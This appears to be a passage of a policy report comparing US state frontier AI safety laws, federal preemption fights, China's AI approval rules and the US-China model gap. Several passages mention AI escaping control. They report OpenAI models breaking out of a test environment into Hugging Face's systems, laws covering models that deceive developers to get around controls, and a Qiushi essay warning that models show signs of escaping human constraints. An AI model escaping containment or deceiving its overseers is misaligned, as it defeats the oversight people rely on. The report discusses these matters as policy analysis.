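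Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't say that any of them would leave. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. Newsom accepted that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing.

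Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adds a second size test, based on the developer's revenue. Either he had changed his mind about regulating by size or size was never his decisive objection. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of developers and in the penalties for violations.

### Three laws from one template

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's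 or user's control. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
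| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Companies with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use; protect whistleblowers | As in California, without the whistleblower rules; also register with the state and pay a fee | As in California; also register with the state and pay a fee |
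| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
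| Trigger | Training a frontier model, with no territorial limit in the text | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in Illinois |

None of these laws forbids developers from releasing a dangerous model. A company could comply by publishing low safety standards and meeting them, though an auditor or journalist might embarrass it by pointing out how low they are.

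The version of New York's law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 was much stricter than the current one. It required annual audits, banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators would amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the provisions that would have restricted developers most. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments dropped the audits and the ban, cut the fines by 90 percent, and brought most of the remaining text into line with California's.

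Illinois restored the audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents, bars the auditor and the audited company from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce, because accountants know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers have little experience with formal audits.

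The New York and Illinois laws combine a location rule with a market-access rule. A developer that builds its models in Texas is still covered if New Yorkers use them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the New York act's explicit reference to the state may also help it in court, because the US Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce elsewhere.

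The laws apply in principle to Chinese developers too, but many of their models fall below the compute threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, activates 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models are larger, but a developer that copies frontier models with less compute can stay exempt for longer than one that advances the frontier. The premise that a rule slows only the home side is therefore closer to the truth here than in Europe, and the laws' effect on the race depends on how much they slow any developer.

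### What developers did

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed in California since Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The following month, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that OpenAI had promised to stay as part of the terms on which his office let the company restructure. Californians can still use the same public models as other Americans.

Anthropic supported SB 53. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three more trade associations opposed it unless legislators made changes, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Industry lobbyists therefore fought this mild bill as well as the stricter SB 1047, which makes their warnings about SB 1047 a little less informative.

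SB 53 probably changed developers' practices less than its length suggests. According to its preamble, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though some didn't report enough. The law turned those promises into legal duties. It also gave the state regular information about the risks of models that developers use only internally, which outsiders rarely see.

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The case shows that the law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks,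 because it is easier to catch a developer breaking a precise one.

Latham & Watkins' July guide describes no fines or court cases under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, so they can't be enforced yet. California's first annual summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027.

Even the summer's laboratory incidents may fall outside the law. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Whether the Hugging Face breach meets that description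 is debatable. SB 1047 would have covered the breach more clearly, because it included models acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

### How much the duties could slow American developers

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to work out what laws like these cost. He starts from the estimate that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years.

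Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already test models for dangerous abilities, and Alexander guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company that has to pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than testing, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. Alexander adds another 1 percent for the laws he thinks safety campaigners will ask for next, which would require outside audits and chips that report their location.

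If each training run costs 2 percent more, the same money buys a run that is smaller by a factor of 1.02, and a tenfold lead becomes

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

The calculation is easy to repeat with higher costs. It can also be converted into time, on the assumption that each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months. The time lost is then the length of the lead multiplied by log₁₀(1 + added cost):

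| Added cost of a training run | A tenfold lead becomes | Time lost from a one-year lead | Time lost from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8-fold | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 9.1-fold | 15 days | 30 days |
| 50% | 6.7-fold | 64 days | 129 days |

An added cost of 10 percent is plausible. Alexander assumes training runs that cost tens of billions of dollars. For a $2.5 billion run, the same $25 million of testing would add 1 percent, and multiplying by ten to account for staff, complexity and delay, as his sources did, gives 10 percent. Adding 50 percent would take a different kind of law, such as one that made developers spend a third of their computing power on safety work.

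On the same assumptions, a one-month delay loses as much of the lead as a 21 percent rise in training costs if the lead is one year, or a 10 percent rise if it is two years. A law that cost almost nothing but delayed development by three months would therefore harm the American position more than anything Alexander considers. The three state laws don't impose such a delay, because a developer may publish its report on the same day as the model and no official has to approve either one.

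The estimate also leaves out liability. The fines are tiny for companies of this size, since Alphabet takes in $1 million in less than a minute and a half. But lawyers can quote a published framework when they sue a developer for negligence, and these laws don't limit what losing such a case could cost. Nobody knows yet how often this will happen.

Critics of safety laws can reasonably answer Alexander that one law leads to more. He listed outside audits among future demands, and Illinois adopted them within a year. New York's financial regulator, which will run the RAISE Act, can consider further reporting requirements. If several states add a duty every year, today's 1 percent will be a poor guide to the cost in 2030, and it might be easier to stop the process now than later. Alexander accepts that safety rules could one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps when China has solved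 its chip shortage and the United States has a smaller lead. But legislators can also loosen the rules, as New York's did when they removed the most costly duties from the RAISE Act before it took effect.

The starting lead matters as much as the cost. If the American advantage were only twofold, which Alexander says could happen if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, a 50 percent increase in costs would cut it to 1.3-fold. He accuses David Sacks and others of inconsistency because they say that safety laws would lose the race but favour selling the chips. The accusation is fair, but it doesn't show that the laws are harmless, since both the laws and the chip sales could reduce the American lead.

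Alexander also argues that safety laws could help the United States stay ahead, because better security against models escaping also keeps out spies, and because a small rule now might prevent a panicked overreaction after a disaster. The security argument would fit SB 1047 better than SB 53. The vetoed bill would have required reasonable protection against sophisticated attackers, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased models and to follow that description, however modest the measures.

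### Colorado's law on everyday uses

Alexander is much more worried about laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205). It covers AI that helps make important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending, education and health care. Organisations that use such AI systems have to assess every year whether the systems discriminate, tell people when AI is involved and let them appeal against decisions. The systems' developers also have duties under the act.

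A frontier developer can pay for a safety team once and spread the cost over hundreds of millions of customers, but a hospital has to assess its own systems however good the underlying model is. Alexander thinks that some organisations would avoid AI altogether and that start-ups would lose out to companies with large legal departments. He believes Chinese leaders are relying on this. They accept, in his account, that their models will be somewhat worse for years and hope to win by putting AI into factories, drones and public services faster than America does.

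The GDPR studies support part of the argument, since that law also burdened small firms more than large ones. But Alexander overstates the burden in Colorado, because the act exempts many organisations with fewer than 50 employees from the yearly assessments if they don't train the system on their own data. The comparison also leaves out the benefit of a right of appeal to people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job. The trust this builds might make people more willing to use AI.

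His distinction is still useful, because politicians who talk about "AI regulation" rarely make it. SB 53 concerns the race to build better models but probably has almost no effect on it. Colorado's act could plausibly slow the adoption of AI, but it would do little to delay AGI.

### Congress refuses, and the president tries alone

The first serious attempt to override these laws came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Abiri writes that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

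That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, had negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When she abandoned it, he and nearly all the other supporters gave up and voted with the majority. Still, many Republicans opposed the moratorium, including seventeen governors who had asked Congress to drop it. Many conservative states had passed their own AI laws, often to protect children or musicians, and didn't want Washington to override them for the sake of technology companies.

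By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the final text did not include it.

Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025, he issued Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state rules. The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026. Her memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026),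 repeats the president's policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance".

A president can give orders to federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws stay in effect under the order until someone challenges them successfully. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since the order and still held in late November that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

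The task force's obvious target was Colorado's act, the only state law the order mentioned specifically. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to stop the act before its planned start on 30 June, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this seems to have been the federal government's first attempt since the order to have a state AI law struck down. The Commerce Department's list had been due on 11 March, but the Justice Department didn't tell Axios whether the lawsuit was part of the same effort, according to *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

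The Justice Department argues that Colorado's AI act violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it forces developers to discriminate by race, sex and other protected characteristics to even out results, while permitting discrimination that promotes diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). This argument has nothing to do with China, and a judge could accept it without weakening SB 53, which doesn't mention discrimination. To overturn the frontier laws, the task force would need a different argument, probably that the laws burden interstate commerce. New York's legislators seem to have prepared for that argument.

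In March the White House published a legislative framework that urged Congress to override state AI laws. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it offered federal oversight, including twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected too. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

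The draft would have placed a greater burden on frontier developers than California's SB 53, which requires no audits. Its sponsors had moved far from the 2025 moratorium, which offered the states nothing in return for blocking their AI laws.

### Is a patchwork of state laws a separate problem?

The Attorney General's memo also quotes the argument, which doesn't depend on China, that regulation by individual states creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and is especially hard on start-ups. Even if each law is cheap to comply with, a company that has to study 50 of them may spend a lot on lawyers, and two states could conceivably impose incompatible requirements.

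This problem is mostly hypothetical for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. Illinois legislators copied the other two states partly to create such a standard, according to the Daily Herald, and the state's House passed the bill unanimously. Latham & Watkins, whose clients have to comply, says that a developer ready for California and New York needs only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin in 2028.

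A developer still has to deal with an emergency services office in California, a financial regulator in New York and a homeland security agency in Illinois. But it can meet all three states' incident deadlines by reporting within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 72 hours otherwise. Most of the duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they affect few start-ups. If all 50 states passed their own versions and each cost a developer $5 million a year, the total would be $250 million a year, or 1 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run Alexander considers.

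The argument is stronger against laws on everyday uses of AI. A small firm that sells hiring software in 20 states may face several definitions of discrimination and several notice requirements, with few customers over whom to spread the cost. These laws also differ from one another more than the frontier laws do, because legislators haven't worked from a single template.

In either case, a patchwork of state laws implies that the country needs one rule, which could be as strict as Congress likes. A moratorium would also produce uniformity, but by leaving every state without protection. The states have made it fairly easy for Congress to take over. California lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least equivalent, if the state has approved it. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois accepts only a federal standard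 that includes audits.

### Federal policy at the end of 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills before Congress that, unlike earlier proposals, would leave stronger state rules in place. None has become law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

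Trahan, who agreed to a three-year freeze in June, now sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

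The falling-behind argument is much stronger against the last two proposals than against anything the states have passed. The MONITOR Act would introduce the prior approval that Cruz blames for Europe's decline, and that even the EU's AI Act doesn't require for general-purpose models. If approval took three months and development stopped in the meantime, the delay would use up a quarter of a one-year lead. In practice, a developer could keep training its next model and use the finished one internally while it waited, so it would mainly lose revenue. Limits on the growth of capabilities, by contrast, are meant to slow development. Their supporters have to argue that the lead is long enough to give up some of it for safety, or that China will slow down too.

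Trump's position shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

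These statements are easier to reconcile if "guardrails" means voluntary ones. In June, Trump had signed an order that set up a government review of new frontier models, and Latham & Watkins notes that developers can choose whether to take part. A voluntary review lets the president respond to public worry without imposing a duty that companies could blame for losing to China, but it does nothing about developers that decline.

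The Democrats' gains in the November midterms make a federal law more likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks these gains could bring a national standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. Meanwhile, New York has opened registration for large developers (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026), and its law takes effect on 1 January, along with the first parts of Illinois's.

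## China: binding rules in a country that is catching up

A Chinese company needs the government's acceptance before it can offer a chatbot to the public at home, though American opponents of AI laws often treat China as a rival that regulates nothing. No American state requires such acceptance, and neither does the EU. China's rules are much closer than Europe's to the prior approval that Cruz complains about, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American ones.

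### From the algorithm registry to AI labels

China had no national law devoted to AI as of early November 2026, but the government planned to write one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). China's binding AI rules are mostly regulations from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, each covering one kind of service.

The algorithm registry came first, in March 2022. It covers recommendation algorithms, such as the one that picks videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. If an algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company has to register it within ten working days of launching the service and describe its type, purpose and risks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes a short version of each entry. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023.

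The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", train on lawfully obtained data, protect users' personal information and remove illegal content. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer that trains on the internet could do. Under the final text, they only have to take effective measures to improve the data.

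Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One label must be visible or audible to the user, and another must be in the file's metadata. Social media platforms have to check uploads for the metadata label and warn users when a post is probably synthetic.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. Its new article commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and also calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. That is much smaller than the EU's fines, but the CAC rarely needs fines because it can order a company to suspend its service.

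### How a company gets a model approved

A company can't launch a generative AI service in China until the CAC accepts its filing. The procedure is therefore an approval in practice, although Chinese officials call it "filing".

The company first tests its own model. A technical standard from 2024 set out the tests, and a national standard with similar tests replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, and the company has to write at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question. The company also has to check its training data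 and discard any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful.

It then sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its question bank, its list of blocked keywords and its instructions for data labelers. Officials test the model with their own questions, and a company whose model fails has to fix it and try again. If the provincial office is satisfied, it sends the file to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. An app that just calls an approved model needs only a simpler local registration.

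The measures set no deadline for approval, and companies generally have to allow several months. Baidu's wait of about six months in 2023 overstates the normal delay, because the rules didn't exist for most of that time. The first approvals came about two weeks after the measures took effect. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, so the procedure hasn't kept many companies off the market.

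The exemptions matter more for the race than the waiting time does. Article 2 of the measures excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, use it internally to write code or do research, and sell access to it abroad without asking the CAC for permission. The filing requirement is a fairly pure market-access rule, so Alibaba can work on its next model while officials review the current one.

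The rule also keeps foreign competitors out. A provider that builds on someone else's model has to choose one that the CAC has accepted, and no leading American model is on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China anyway. So a Chinese company that waits three months for approval of its chatbot loses little in its home market to American companies, its strongest rivals.

Beijing might narrow the exemption for exports. In July 2026, Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

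### Political content first, loss of control later

The first category in the list of 31 risks is content that violates core socialist values, such as calls to overthrow the political system or split the country. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The 2024 standard also tells providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help with biological or chemical weapons, but none of its tests measures these dangers or a model's ability to break into computer systems.

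Western frontier rules have nearly the opposite priorities. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk and does not cover chatbots' political output. Anyone comparing how strictly China and the United States regulate AI has to specify whether they mean rules on political content or on catastrophic risk.

Chinese policymakers began to pay more attention to the risk of losing control of AI in 2026. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the same risks Anthropic's researchers warn about. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that Beijing's latest AI safety framework warns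 that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin reports that the agency also promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. That normally includes training, which the 2023 measures barely regulate unless the model is for the public. But in the same speech, Wang also promised laws to secure data and computing power for the industry, and gave no date for any of them.

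Two weeks later, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, printed an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan (青原). *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the warning on the journal's website on 27 November, so the warning was probably deliberate.

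Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The essay also calls on governments to leave industry room to experiment, accuses unnamed countries of splitting the world's AI supply chain with export controls, and proposes starting cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

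The essay is good evidence that a person can warn about extinction in the Party's own journal, but much weaker evidence that the Party will make Chinese developers slow down. None of the binding rules changed in November.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Abiri's benchmark figures, which showed the gap almost closing by early 2025, are now out of date. Several organisations have since measured the gap in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence and Stanford University.

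| Estimate from | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford University | Scores of the top American and Chinese models, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
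| Bloomberg Intelligence | Scores of the top American and Chinese models, autumn 2026 | About 3 percent, down from 9 in May and 15 earlier in the year |

The percentages are the least useful measures of the gap. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7 percent, and two months later Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 percent, so they must be using different scales. Neither figure measures how long China would need to catch up.

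CAISI's method is easier to interpret. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

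DeepSeek's own test results put the model only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On a well-known test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90 percent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On a software test that CAISI had never published, they got 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, but not to questions they haven't seen. CAISI is part of a government that wants to win the race, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, so its estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's.

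Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, narrowed the gap again. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reports that it ranked third in the world for model intelligence. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot selected, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI then jointly tested K3's hacking skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat every other open-weight model but trailed the best American models by a wide margin and couldn't manage the hardest exploits.

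It soon lost its place as the best open-weight model for hacking. In September, an American developer reported that a new model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By the House Homeland Security Committee's (2026) own dates, Chinese models were still five months behind in cybersecurity, though the committee takes the result as proof that they are no longer "safely six months behind." More worrying, anyone can now download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

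Chinese developers have matched each American advance within 4 to 14 months, so no single model keeps its lead for long. The United States has nonetheless stayed ahead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to late 2025 was American, and the eight-month lag that CAISI reported in 2026 is close to the average for those years. Epoch AI's open-weight figure suggests that the lag has since shortened, perhaps by a few months, but that figure compares open models with closed ones, and so compares China with America only indirectly.

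### Chips against registration rules

If Chinese developers are seven or eight months behind, US export controls may be part of the reason. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to get around them. Chinese companies have managed with stockpiled chips, domestic chips, chips smuggled through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and computing power rented in data centres abroad.

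The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected how much computing power the United States and China would each add in 2026, Astral Codex Ten reports. Without chip smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, about twice as much.

Alexander puts the value of a tenfold advantage at one to two years. If every doubling is worth the same number of months, as in the earlier calculation for American state laws, the scenarios convert into time by multiplying that lead by log₁₀ of the advantage:

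| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage in added compute | Lead if tenfold is worth one year | Lead if tenfold is worth two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31-fold | 18 months | 36 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| Large legal chip sales | About 2-fold | 4 months | 7 months |

These leads would develop only if the proportions lasted for years, because a single year's purchases don't replace the chips a country already has. They also seem too long, since the United States has had roughly a tenfold advantage, yet the measured lag is about eight months. Chinese developers seem to make up part of their chip shortage in other ways. If a tenfold advantage produces a lag of only eight months, smuggling shortens China's lag by about four months, and large chip sales would shorten it by more than five.

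If Chinese AI rules raised the cost of training by 10 percent, which is a high guess for keyword lists and test questions, they would set a Chinese developer back by about ten days on the same scale. Smuggled chips would make twelve times as much difference.

The comparison would be very different if registration delayed development itself. A three-month halt before each new model would set China back nearly as much as smuggling helps it. The exemption for research, internal use and exports prevents such a delay, so it probably matters more to China's competitiveness than anything in the tests.

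Washington has both loosened and tightened China's access to chips. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200 chip, which is from an older generation than the one in the Institute for Progress scenario. In November 2026, a new Commerce Department rule restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres overseas. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how the rule puts pressure on Chinese developers at the same time as American labs clamp down on copying. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the two measures are delaying flagship models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

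Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm from the US curbs, but it also needs investors, which gives it a reason to play the harm down. If the estimate is right, one American rule could delay the development of a Chinese model by longer than Baidu waited for approval in 2023.

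The clampdown on copying targets distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate filings and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says some developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect that output.

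tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, draw the useful distinction between capabilities that China develops with its own computing power, talent and data and those it derives from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and so on. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which depends on how much of China's progress is derived. The November measures are an accidental experiment on this question. Should Chinese models drop well behind during 2027, with their developers as skilled as before, a large part of their earlier progress must have come from American chips and models.

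### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies are choosing much cheaper models that are a few months old, even as American politicians worry about a lead measured in months. China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, in the 30 days to early October, with about 85 trillion tokens, according to China Daily. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash came third. The ranking exaggerates China's share of the whole market because developers who use OpenRouter tend to compare prices.

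On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into this trend. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. Another version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It told the committees that replacing one of them, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

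Both companies downloaded the models for free and have paid Chinese developers nothing, so trade figures and spending data miss almost all of this use. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk that customers' data will end up in China.

The chairs compare the trend with Huawei. In 2012, a congressional committee warned that the company's network equipment was a threat, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to create a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs think AI will be harder to remove, since anyone can modify a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products. They warn that removing it would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

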